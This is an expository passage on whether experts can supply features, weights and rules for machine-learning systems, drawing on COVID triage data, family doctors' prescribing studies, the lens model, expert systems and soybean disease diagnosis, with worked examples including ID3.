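The members of the public were 234 people without particular medical expertise, recruited online. With all the training data, the program's own order left the least uncertainty at every step. The public's orders did worse than a random order for the first few features and consistently better from the fifth onwards.

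The experts' list also did worse than random at first, and with two features it did worse than using no features at all. Those two were contact with an infected person and a respiratory symptom, each worth 3 points. In these records, respiratory symptoms correlated only weakly with infection, at about 0.1. Contact had a correlation of about −0.1, so patients who reported it were slightly less likely to be infected.

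That seems implausible for an infectious disease. Hanselle and colleagues suggest that people who knew they had been exposed may have got tested even without clear symptoms, while others got tested because they felt ill. The records fit this explanation, as patients who reported contact were less likely to have a fever or respiratory symptom.

An invented town shows how this can reverse the direction of a feature. Suppose everyone with a known contact gets tested, but people without one get tested only if they have symptoms:

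| | Infected in the whole town | Infected among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Known contact | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| No known contact | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

Contact makes infection five times as likely in the town but less than half as likely among people at the clinic, because most of the healthy people without a known contact stayed at home.

So the experts could be right about how COVID spreads and still give bad advice about the clinic's patients. A program that learns from the clinic's records will count contact as evidence against infection, which is correct as long as people keep deciding to get tested in the same way. If the clinic began testing the whole town, contact would again be a sign of infection, and the program's points would be wrong.

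The comparison with a random order also put the experts at a disadvantage. Their points were fixed in advance and could only be positive, while the points in every other list came from the data and could be negative. For example, a random list that started with contact could subtract points for it, but the experts' list had to add 3. A fairer test of their choice of features would have kept their order and let the program set the points, as the researchers did for the public. Even that would have tested only how well the experts ranked features, because every list drew on the same 11 and nobody had to think of a new one.

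### Why a short list helps when cases are few

Hanselle and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training data, or about 93 patients, of whom only about eight would have had COVID. This time the experts' list left less uncertainty than the program's from the seventh feature onwards. It also had a lower expected loss from the third feature onwards, when a missed infection was counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The public's orders also overtook the program's on both measures, but later than the experts' list did. By the end, even the random order had a slightly lower expected loss than the program's.

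The program did worse because, with few cases, a useless feature can easily look useful by luck. In Raghavan and colleagues' collection of news stories, there were 33,378 words and phrases to choose from. Imagine that each was a coin flip with no connection to the topic. The chance that a particular coin flip matches the labels of seven stories is 1 in $2^7$, or 1 in 128, so we would expect this many useless features to look perfect:

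$$\frac{33{,}378}{2^7} \approx 261$$

With 22 labelled stories, the expected number falls to about 0.008. If an expert had cut the list to 20 words, the expected number would be about 0.16 even with seven stories. These numbers are only an illustration, because real words don't behave like coin flips and most are rare, but they show why either a short list or a large set of labelled cases can solve the problem.

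Raghavan and colleagues measured how much a short list of features could help by simulating an ideal adviser that knew the correct label of every document and used the labels to pick the best features. They trained a program with and without this help and scored it each time by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the documents on a topic and is usually right about the ones it picks.

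| Task | 7 documents: all features | 7 documents: best features | 22 documents: all features | 22 documents: best features | 1,000 documents: all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 20 newsgroup topics | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 10 Reuters news topics | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
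| 10 news events | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

With seven labelled documents, the adviser raised the score for cars and motorcycles from 0.43 to 0.72. With 22, the gain was much smaller. The gain shrank in four of the five rows and grew slightly in the fifth, news events. With 1,000 documents, the program did better when it kept every feature.

The best length for the list also changed with the number of documents. In 31 of the 42 sorting tasks, the best list had at least as many features with 22 documents as with seven. A designer who starts with a short list should therefore be ready to lengthen it as labelled cases come in.

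No real person could match this adviser, so the gains are close to an upper limit. But when Raghavan and colleagues simulated training with the features their participants had chosen, the program still learned significantly faster than it did from labelled documents alone. They suggest asking for features while people label documents, because reading can reveal features that people would otherwise miss. Someone who didn't know what "ct" meant might work it out after seeing it in a few earnings stories.

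Medical reports pose a similar problem, with many possible features and few labelled examples. In *Classification algorithms applied to narrative reports*, researchers tested how well several kinds of learning program could find six conditions in 200 chest X-ray reports. Software first turned the text into coded findings, and the researchers then reduced the number of findings so the programs wouldn't learn chance patterns. Choosing the findings by medical knowledge worked significantly better than choosing them by statistics from the training reports.

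The benefit doesn't seem to depend on one type of learner. *Identifying relevant medical reports from an assorted report collection* notes that Wilcox and colleagues, working on the same six conditions, found that medical knowledge significantly improved several methods, including decision trees and a method that compares each report with the most similar reports in its training data. On tasks like this, expert knowledge can matter more than the choice of learning algorithm, and it can be easier to obtain than the labelled reports a program would need without it.

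The evidence from other fields is mixed. Hanselle and colleagues mention two studies of the same prediction problem in social science. In one, a model with four features based on social-science knowledge rivalled models with 10,000 features. In the other, human help was less useful than the researchers had expected.

### Getting a short list without asking experts

Designers can sometimes get a good short list of features from written sources. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Toward high-throughput phenotyping*, using hospital records to identify patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and then those among them who also had coronary artery disease. Doctors can choose the features for such a search, but when they also write the rules, agreeing on everything can take weeks or months.

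Yu and colleagues' program read articles about each disease on Wikipedia and Medscape, a medical reference site, and collected every medical concept it recognised that could be relevant, including symptoms, drugs and tests. This gave 814 concepts for arthritis and 522 for coronary disease. The program then searched the hospital's notes and removed concepts that were very rare, very common or only weakly correlated with mentions of the disease. That left 34 concepts for arthritis and 61 for coronary disease. The researchers added to each list the number of notes a patient had and the number of times the billing code for the disease appeared.

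They then trained the same type of model twice, once on the automatic list and once on a list that doctors had chosen. The arthritis data had 435 labeled patients, and the coronary disease data had 758. The AUC in the table is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. The last column shows the share of patients with the disease that the model correctly flags when it wrongly flags 5% of those without it.

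| Disease | Source of features | Number of features | AUC | Patients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Automatic | 36 | 0.951 | 70.1% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Doctors | 23 | 0.938 | 65.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | Automatic | 63 | 0.929 | 71.1% |
| Coronary artery disease | Doctors | 33 | 0.929 | 70.1% |

The automatic features did as well as the doctors' or slightly better. The advantage for arthritis is small. About 98 of the 435 patients had the disease, so the gap of 4.9 percentage points is about five of them. But even just matching the doctors' features is a good result, because the method needs so little of doctors' time.

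The program still relied on expert knowledge, because it chose among concepts that people who knew about the diseases had thought worth mentioning in the articles. Yu and colleagues report that earlier models which used tens of thousands of features from clinical notes, without this kind of selection, were less accurate than models with features chosen by experts. They attribute this to the many uninformative features, which do the most damage when there are few labelled patients.

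The method also shows that a designer with few *labelled* cases need not rely on interviews. Yu and colleagues chose their concepts using notes from a much larger group of 46,568 patients, and no doctor had to label these notes first. Few designers outside large hospitals will have a collection that size, but many have far more unlabelled records than labelled ones.

Written sources have gaps too. Yu and colleagues tested only two diseases, both with thorough articles, and they warn that the online material may be less complete for others. The material is also general. A reader might learn from an article on heart disease in pregnancy that some patients need heart monitoring, but not which room on a particular ward has the equipment.

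## Can experts say how much each feature counts?

A doctor who names blood pressure and smoking as reasons to prescribe a drug hasn't said which matters more, or by how much. Psychologists test whether people know this by comparing the weights people state with the weights estimated by fitting a statistical model to their decisions. For decades, most researchers took the results as evidence that people have poor insight into their own judgments.

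### Captured weights and stated weights

In policy capturing, one person judges a long series of cases that all have the same features. A doctor might say how likely she would be to give a drug to each of 100 patients. A regression then finds the weights that come closest to reproducing her judgments:

$$\hat Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the predicted judgment, each $X$ is a feature, each $b$ is its weight and $b_0$ is a constant. The regression chooses the weights and constant that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual judgments. Because age and cholesterol have different units, researchers usually standardise the features and judgments first. Each weight then gives the change in the predicted judgment, in standard deviations, when that feature rises by one standard deviation.

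The researchers also ask the same person for stated weights. Hoffman proposed having people divide 100 points among the features, and this became the most common method. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a thesis on British family doctors, lists several others. People can rate each feature on a scale, divide a pie chart, compare features two at a time, or estimate in how many of 50 cases a feature influenced them.

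The choice of method seems to matter little. In a 1975 study reported by Harries, Cook and Stewart tried seven methods on people judging 50 applications at a university. For financial aid applications with three features, the stated weights accounted for 72 to 76% of the variation in people's judgments, depending on the method, and the captured weights for 79 to 83%. For graduate school applications with seven features, the stated weights accounted for 49 to 58% and the captured weights for 67 to 76%.

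### What the usual scores hide

Suppose a doctor's captured weights, scaled to add up to 100, are very uneven, but she divides her own 100 points almost equally:

| Feature | Captured weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 60 | 35 |
| Age | 30 | 35 |
| Family history | 10 | 30 |

The most common score for insight is the correlation between the two columns, which is about 0.80. That seems high for someone who thinks her features count about equally when one counts six times as much as another. The correlation ignores how spread out the stated weights are, so it would still be 0.80 if she had said 50, 50 and 0. With only three features, a high score can also easily be luck, since three random numbers would score at least 0.80 about one time in five.

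Another approach is to compare the predictions that the two sets of weights make. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the predictions from captured weights $w$ and stated weights $v$ correlate at:

$$\frac{\sum w_iv_i}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}} = \frac{3450}{\sqrt{4600}\,\sqrt{3350}} \approx 0.88$$

So the doctor's stated weights would rank patients much as the captured ones do. But they add very little to knowing the direction in which each feature pushes her, because someone who knew only that could weight all three features equally and score 0.85.

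The 0.88 is also an average over all patients, and for some of them the two formulas disagree badly. For a patient whose blood pressure is one standard deviation above average and whose other two features are one below, the captured weights give 60 − 30 − 10 = 20, which favours treatment, while the stated weights give 35 − 35 − 30 = −30.

### Family doctors and cholesterol drugs

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) tested 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth. On a computer, each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and clicked on a line from 0 to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers generated each patient's 13 features at random so that no two features would be strongly correlated.

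Immediately afterwards, the doctors said which way each feature had pushed them and rated its influence on these decisions from 0 to 10. The table compares their answers with the regressions for some of the features. Thirty-three doctors gave usable judgments and 34 gave ratings.

| Feature | Doctors with a significant captured weight (of 33) | Doctors who said it counted (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 34 |
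| Diabetes | 22 | 31 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 16 | 27 |
| Smoking | 14 | 30 |
| High blood pressure | 8 | 32 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 6 | 28 |
| Occupation | 3 | 10 |

The doctors were right about cholesterol, but most of them also believed they had considered family history and blood pressure, and the regressions showed little sign that they had. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew these risks were medically relevant but found it too hard to weigh so many at once.

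The gap in the table looks larger than it is, because a weight that isn't significant need not be zero. For a typical doctor in this study, a captured weight had to reach roughly 0.14 to count as significant, which is over a third of the average weight for cholesterol. A doctor could give family history a small influence and still appear in the table to have ignored it.

The average weights are better evidence, since chance errors tend to cancel out across 33 doctors. Family history had an average captured weight of 0.06, about a sixth of cholesterol's 0.38, yet the doctors' median ratings were 7 for family history and 9 for cholesterol. Diabetes also had a median rating of 7, although its captured weight was 0.15. The doctors gave the same rating to features that had quite different effects on their decisions, so overly cautious use of the rating scale can't be the only explanation.

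The doctors' errors were mostly overstatements of a feature's influence. They were usually right when they said a feature hadn't influenced them, but the features they rated highly sometimes had a large effect and sometimes almost none. A designer could therefore be fairly confident in dropping features that an expert dismisses, but should check the ones the expert calls important.

The designer also needs to ask which way each feature counts, because doctors who could all list "smoking" as relevant may count it in opposite directions. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, but 19 doctors said they were less likely to treat smokers and 11 said they were more likely to. In the regressions, 11 doctors had a significant weight against treating smokers and three had one in favour. Some doctors thought the drug would be wasted on smokers, and others withheld it to press patients to quit.

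Harries's thesis draws on the same research and adds two more decisions, about drugs to prevent migraine and about hormone replacement therapy (HRT):

| Decision | Doctors | Correlation between stated and captured weights | Variation explained by stated weights | Variation explained by captured weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drugs | 33 | 0.66 | 21% | 42% |
| Migraine prevention | 34 | 0.69 | 36% | 64% |
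| HRT | 12 | 0.67 | 27% | 47% |

The captured weights have an unfair advantage in the last two columns because the regression fitted them to these same decisions. Fitting 13 weights to 130 cases would explain about 10% of the variation even if the doctor had clicked at random, but that isn't enough to account for the gap.

The correlations also partly reflect whether doctors knew the direction of each feature's influence, since weights against prescribing count as negative. When Harries compared only the sizes of the weights, using the last 100 cholesterol cases, the average correlation was 0.51. Some of that drop may come from using fewer cases, but it suggests that doctors knew the direction of a feature's influence better than its size.

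### Recognising a policy and choosing what to look at

Perhaps the doctors knew their weights but couldn't express them as numbers. Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, tested this by asking 32 family doctors to recognise their own policies. According to Harries's thesis, about ten months after the original decisions, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of captured weights, including their own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. They then did the same with charts of stated weights. A doctor choosing at random would include the right chart 25% of the time.

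For cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors (57%) included their captured policy and 18 (60%) included their stated one. For migraine, 12 of 30 (40%) included their captured policy, and the same number included their stated one. Too few doctors did the HRT version for us to conclude much from it.

These scores are clearly better than guessing, but a doctor can recognise a chart without knowing most of the weights on it. For example, a doctor who knows he avoids prescribing to smokers can rule out every chart on which smoking counts in favour of treatment. Doctors also found it harder to recognise their policies for migraine, where the policies were more alike, even though they had stated their weights slightly better for that decision. The doctors who recognised their captured policies had not stated their weights significantly more accurately than those who didn't.

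The recognition test came from Reilly and Doherty, who used it on students judging job offers in 1989 and possible roommates in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992). In their review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) report that the students recognised their policies much better than their stated weights would suggest. The students evidently knew something about their policies that helped them pick out a chart. But when the researchers tried both sets of weights on new cases, the weights captured by regression predicted almost every student's judgments better than the stated weights did.

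In their second study, Harries, Evans and Dennis looked at what information doctors chose to see. Thirty doctors made more decisions about cholesterol drugs, but each feature stayed hidden until the doctor asked for it. The thesis gives the detailed comparison for 19 of them. It leaves out the doctors whose captured weights had changed since the first study and one whose decisions the regression fitted poorly.

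These 19 doctors had rated the importance of each feature months earlier. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often they now looked at each feature, but at only 0.46 with its captured weight. How often they looked at a feature predicted its weight about as well as their ratings did. Harries, Evans and Dennis suggest that doctors know how much they attend to each piece of information, rather than how much it affects their decisions.

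If so, the doctors are good evidence for both halves of Gombolay and colleagues' claim, because they could report what they looked at but not how strongly it influenced them. Harries also considers another possibility. Doctors may both look at a feature and call it important because they were taught that it should matter. In that case, their ratings would describe good practice in general, and a designer could get much the same information from a textbook.

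### The older evidence

The doctors' results fit a view that goes back at least to 1971, when Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early research. They found "serious discrepancies" between stated and captured weights. They also found that people overestimated how much minor features influenced them and underestimated the major ones. In a study the following year, Slovic and colleagues had 13 professional stockbrokers judge shares on eight features. Newell and Shanks give the correlation between the brokers' stated and captured weights as only 0.34.

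Students made similar mistakes. In one study that Harries cites, 98% of participants said they had used all four available features, but the regressions showed that only 26% had.

Weighting every feature equally can predict experts' judgments better than the weights they state. Harries reports on a 1986 study by Kirwan and colleagues in which 89 doctors assessed patients with rheumatoid arthritis. For 49 of the doctors, equal weights predicted their judgments better than their stated weights did. On average, stated weights explained 39% of the variation in judgments and equal weights explained 41%. Neither set of weights was fitted to the judgments, so this comparison is fairer than one between stated weights and captured weights, which are fitted to them.

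Other studies found that people had more insight into their own judgments. In Fisch and colleagues' study of doctors' judgments about depression, the weights the doctors stated explained 49% of the variation, while equal weights explained 25%. Harries concludes that stated weights generally do better than equal ones and describes people's insight as moderate. The evidence is consistent with that, and calling their insight "poor" seems too strong.

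### How good insight can look poor

Comparing stated with captured weights assumes that the captured ones are correct. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a mismatch could come from mistakes in either. He describes a formula that used seven features to predict whether students would get a university place. When he analysed the formula's predictions with the same regression he used on people, only five features were significant. By the same test, a person who correctly reported using all seven would seem to have overestimated the number.

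Noisy decisions cause part of the problem. If a doctor gives different answers to the same case on different days, the weights captured from her decisions are less exact. Going by the averages in the cholesterol study, a doctor who stated her weights perfectly would still have scored a correlation of only about 0.9. She also states each weight only once, while the regression draws on every decision she makes. If her ratings on two occasions correlated at 0.7, she could expect a score of at most about 0.76, so 0.66 looks respectable.

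Noise doesn't explain everything, though. The doctors tended to overrate the same features, such as family history, whereas random errors would have shown no pattern across the group.

Correlated features are a subtler problem. Newell and Shanks repeat an example from Harries, Evans and Dennis about a doctor who treats being overweight and having high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because real patients often have both. In an experiment that makes the two features independent, she may respond to being overweight in one case and to high blood pressure in the next. A regression on her judgments then gives each feature a moderate weight, although she rates both as very important.

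Reilly and Doherty's second study supports this explanation. Some students judged roommates whose features were correlated as in real life, while for others the features were close to independent. Harries lists the average agreement between stated and captured weights:

| Number of features | Independent features | Realistic features |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Researchers can't fix the problem just by using realistic cases, because correlated features also make captured weights less precise. If two features correlate at 0.9, the margin of error on each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were independent. A regression might then give nearly all the weight to one feature, such as blood pressure, when the doctor uses both equally.

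A plain weighted sum may also be the wrong model. Suppose a doctor considers a patient's attitude to treatment only when the patient's heart risk is high. Attitude then decides some cases and is irrelevant in the rest, so its average weight is small. Harries tested whether such patterns explained the doctors' apparent lack of insight and concluded that they didn't, though they could still matter elsewhere. Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to ask 19 flight instructors how they made their judgments. For 12 of the 19, the policies they described predicted their judgments better than captured weights did. This is one of the better results for experts, and the interviews gave them more room to explain than a request for points would have.

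### People who report their weights well

Asking people for weights during a task works better than asking at the end. Lagnado and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, had people learn to make predictions from four features. In this kind of task, as *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* (2014) describes it, participants see up to three of four shapes, guess whether it will rain or be sunny, and then find out whether they were right. Each shape makes one kind of weather more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

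In one experiment, after every prediction, participants rated how much they had relied on each feature. Lagnado and colleagues compared these ratings with weights from regressions on a moving window of recent predictions, which let them follow the weights as people learned. According to Newell and Shanks, the ratings closely matched the regression weights, and participants could tell strong features from weak ones fairly early. In a further experiment, having to give ratings didn't change how accurate the predictions were.

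These participants were learning an artificial task with four features. A doctor with years of practice may have forgotten how she came to weigh her evidence, or may never have known. Still, a designer could use the same method and ask an expert after each case what influenced her, so she doesn't have to average over a hundred cases in her head.

Morris and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that people can know their own weights, though their participants were members of the public choosing homes and films. The average correlation between stated and captured weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could score almost perfectly just by naming it. Excluding people who relied on a single attribute lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for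 films.

The researchers also checked whether people had worked out their weights by watching themselves choose. They showed each of 421 observers all the choices one original participant had made, and paid them to estimate that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. So people seem to know something about their own weights that isn't visible in their choices.

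Decision scientists didn't expect such good results. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, and asked them about it right afterwards. Experts at work don't usually get this help.

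Even so, participants in the film study scored lower than the family doctors, who scored 0.66 to 0.69. Morris and colleagues call their participants' accuracy "sometimes startling", while Evans and colleagues call the doctors' insight "fairly low". The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks had different numbers of features and the researchers fitted the weights differently. But the contrast shows how much a researcher's verdict depends on what they expected.

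### Why wrong weights may cost little

For a designer, the practical question is how much worse a system's decisions become when the stated weights are wrong. Often the answer is not much, which is why Dawes could argue in 1979 for giving every feature equal weight. In the worked example, badly mistaken weights still gave predictions that correlated at 0.88 with the captured ones. That was for uncorrelated features. If every pair of features correlates at 0.5, the figure rises to:

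$$\frac{0.5 \times 3450 + 0.5 \times 10{,}000}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 4600 + 0.5 \times 10{,}000}\,\sqrt{0.5 \times 3350 + 0.5 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.96$$

The 10,000 is the product of the two totals of 100 points. When features rise and fall together, giving too much weight to one and too little to another makes less difference, because a patient who is high on one tends to be high on both. This correlation also makes an expert's weights harder to measure.

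This tolerance has limits. Each feature must count in the right direction, and the family doctors disagreed even about which way smoking should count. The features must also be on comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate. And if features that ought to move together are negatively correlated, the errors can matter more.

The tolerance also shrinks when the list contains features that don't matter. Suppose a doctor uses four of 13 uncorrelated features, all equally, but says that all 13 count the same. Predictions from her stated weights would correlate at only 0.55 with those from her real ones. The family doctors' tendency to overrate minor features is therefore more serious than mixing up the order of the top three or four. A learning program can find out which features to ignore if it has enough records, but a designer who has few records and relies on the experts'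 points can't.

A high correlation may not be good enough for individual decisions. A system that ranks patients for a routine check can tolerate small errors. But if a system withholds treatment from patients below a fixed score, every patient whose score falls on the wrong side of that cutoff gets the wrong decision.

### Why a model can beat the expert it copies

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg argued in 1970 that a model of an expert's judgments can predict the truth better than the expert does, even though the model learns only from those judgments, not from the right answers. The usual explanation is that people apply their own policies inconsistently, while the model applies the expert's policy the same way every time.

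Brunswik's lens model shows how much better a regression model of an expert's judgments can predict the outcome than the expert herself. If her deviations from her own weights are pure noise, her judgments correlate with the outcome at $G \times R_e \times R_i$, and the regression model's predictions correlate with it at $G \times R_e$. Suppose $G$ is 0.8, $R_e$ is 0.7 and $R_i$ is 0.65, which is about how well regressions fitted the cholesterol decisions. The correlation is then 0.36 for the expert and 0.56 for the regression model.

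Any mistakes in the expert's weights carry over to the model, because $G$ is the same for both. The model's success isn't evidence that the weights are good, because in Dawes's comparisons, random weights with the right directions did at least as well as the judges. Much of the benefit can come from applying any sensible formula consistently, and a formula made from stated weights would be just as consistent.

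Goldberg's argument also depends on the expert's deviations being noise. They may instead contain information that the model lacks, and the full lens equation, which Harries gives, has a second term for this:

$$r_a = G R_e R_i + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_i^2}$$

$C$ is the correlation between the part of the judgments that the expert's weights don't explain and the part of the outcomes that the best weights don't explain. It is positive when an expert departs from her usual weights for good reasons, such as something she noticed about a patient that isn't among the features. With the numbers above, the expert is as accurate as her model when $C$ is about 0.36 and more accurate when $C$ is higher.

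The psychologist Paul Meehl found what looked like such a case in 1965, when he reviewed the one study he knew of in which clinicians had clearly done better than a formula. Harries reports that Meehl concluded the clinicians had seen signs in their patients that the formula did not include.

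## Can experts write down their rules and steps?

A weight measures how much a feature counts on average, but many decisions also depend on exceptions and on the order in which someone checks things. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried to get whole procedures from experts to build expert systems, programs that give a specialist's advice and can explain it. Usually a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist at length and turned the answers into if-then rules for the program.

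### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In 1977 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called getting knowledge from experts the "bottleneck problem" in building expert systems. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, considers one finished rule per person per day adequate progress. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, puts the typical rate at a few rules a day and says a complex task may need hundreds or thousands.

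At one rule per working day, a system with 2,000 rules would take one person about eight years. Shapiro reports that the largest systems built this way didn't have many more rules than that. He also cites an estimate that a chess grandmaster knows about 50,000 patterns. A pattern isn't always the same as a rule, but if it were, writing them down at the same rate would take about 200 years.

Progress was slow partly because experts had little time, few of them knew how to program, and the engineer had to find and fix contradictions in what they said. Slow progress therefore doesn't prove that experts can't explain themselves. But Shapiro thinks the main difficulty is that explaining is a separate skill. A chemical company hires a specialist in mass spectroscopy to interpret spectra, not to describe how she does it, and she has probably forgotten much of how she learned.

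Michie (1985) went further in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, writing that tests at his Edinburgh laboratory had shown that the more complex a skill is, the less of it experts can put into words. He gives no figures, and his laboratory had developed a rival method that was already on sale, so his claim is best read as an informed opinion.

The rival method was to have a program learn rules from examples of experts' decisions. Someone still had to list the features, but Michie didn't expect this to be a problem. He wrote that an expert "has no trouble in knowing what low-level measurements are relevant", however badly she explains her rules. Gombolay and colleagues made a very similar claim more than 30 years later. Michie added that experts often name measurements that turn out to be unnecessary, but the program can leave these out of its rules.

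### Soybean diseases

Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, first published in 1980, compared two ways of obtaining rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set of rules came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. A program learned the other set from cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

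*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) explains how both sets worked. The team, which included plant pathologists, chose features relevant to diagnosis that a grower could check in the field without special training or a microscope. Examples are the month, the amount of rain and whether leaf spots have yellow halos.

The pathologists' rules divided the signs of each disease into significant and confirmatory ones. For powdery mildew, the significant signs were that it was August or September, the leaves were abnormal and mildew was growing on their upper surface. The confirmatory signs were below-normal rain and a temperature that was normal or higher. The program averaged each group and combined them:

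$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times \text{significant} + 0.2 \times \text{confirmatory}$$

A plant with all three significant signs and one of the two confirmatory signs scores $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. If the mildew is on the lower surface instead, the score falls to about 0.63. The program ignored any disease that scored below 0.65, so it would no longer suggest powdery mildew.

The pathologists could also describe exceptions that a plain list of weights can't express. For example, they expected a plant with downy mildew to have abnormal, mouldy seeds in September or October, but considered the seeds irrelevant in other months.

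The learned rules looked quite different. One diagnosed purple seed stain if a plant met either of two sets of conditions. The first set had eight conditions, including purple seeds. The second required only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, whether or not the seeds were purple. Such a rule can work if other diseases in the records rarely show the same combination, but a pathologist would be unlikely to write it.

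Michalski and colleagues tested both sets on 340 cases:

| Result | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

These are probably the results of the 1980 experiment. Both reports had 340 test cases, although the 1983 report describes a system with 41 features and 17 diseases, and the 1980 paper used 35 features and 15 diseases. The details of the earlier data come from letters by Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham. Bloedorn passed them on to the keepers of a public data collection in *Soybean data explanation* (1992). According to Edwards, the program in the 1980 paper learned from 290 cases.

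The pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease but often ranked another one above it. The pathologists may have described what each disease typically looks like, whereas the program learned how to tell the diseases apart.

### Was the comparison fair?

Both sets of rules used the same features, so the learned rules' advantage didn't come from better information about the plants. But the researchers, not the pathologists, assumed the split of 0.8 and 0.2 between significant and confirmatory signs. They also chose a separate scoring method and cutoff for each set of rules by experiment. Different choices might have changed the gap in either direction.

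The pathologists also had to describe their reasoning using only features that a grower could check. A pathologist who normally uses a microscope would have to invent a new procedure, and might find that harder than describing her usual one.

Feedback can greatly improve written rules. Michie describes an earlier soybean study, from 1976, in which the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen wrote rules that were right 83% of the time on 376 new cases. A program's learned rules got all but one right. Jacobsen then worked hard on his own rules and raised their accuracy to 93%, closing more than half of the gap. If he used the same test cases to revise them, 93% overstates their accuracy on new cases. He still decided to use the program's rules as his reference from then on.

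Edwards found possible mistakes in the written rules when she tried to repeat the 1980 results. The pathologists' rule for one root disease required below-normal rain, but all ten cases of it in her copy of the test data had above-normal rain. She concluded that the condition should be reversed. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or higher rainfall and the learned rule required normal or lower. Her copy of the data matched the learned rule, but a different file from Michalski's group matched the pathologists' rule.

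She could not reproduce the published results by hand, and her copy was evidently not identical to the original data. But only 20 of the 340 test cases involved these two diseases, so mistakes in the rules for them probably explain little of the 26-point gap. The soybean work is fairly good evidence that experts' rules can be much worse than their features. The pathologists still explained their reasoning fairly well, since their first attempt put the right disease on a short list almost every time.

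### How a program builds a decision tree

Quinlan's program ID3 builds a decision tree from cases with known answers. At each step, it picks the feature that most reduces uncertainty about the answer and splits the cases by that feature. It then repeats the process within each group.

Quinlan illustrates this with 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some activity and five unsuitable. Four features describe each morning: the outlook, the temperature, the humidity and whether it is windy. For a group with $p$ suitable and $n$ unsuitable mornings, the uncertainty in bits is:

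$$I(p,n) = -\frac{p}{p+n}\log_2\frac{p}{p+n} - \frac{n}{p+n}\log_2\frac{n}{p+n}$$

A fair coin flip has an uncertainty of one bit, and a group with only one kind of morning has none. For all 14 mornings, $I(9,5)$ is 0.940. Splitting them by outlook gives three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

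The program averages the uncertainties, counting each group by its size, and subtracts the result from the original figure:

$$\text{gain} = 0.940 - \left(\tfrac{5}{14}\times 0.971 + \tfrac{4}{14}\times 0 + \tfrac{5}{14}\times 0.971\right) = 0.940 - 0.694 = 0.246$$

The gains for the other features are 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so the program splits on outlook first. Every overcast morning is suitable, so that branch is finished. Humidity perfectly separates the suitable sunny mornings from the unsuitable ones, and wind does the same for the rainy mornings. The finished tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly without using temperature, which is why Michie wasn't worried about experts who name too many features.

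Wind seemed almost useless at first, with a gain of only 0.048, but the tree needs it because two of the rainy mornings differ only in wind, and only the calm one was suitable. Quinlan calls a set of features "inadequate" when cases with different outcomes match on every feature, as with the triage list that left out looking pale and clammy. An expert can therefore make a list inadequate by leaving out a feature that seems unimportant on its own.

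### Chess endgames and the cost of good features

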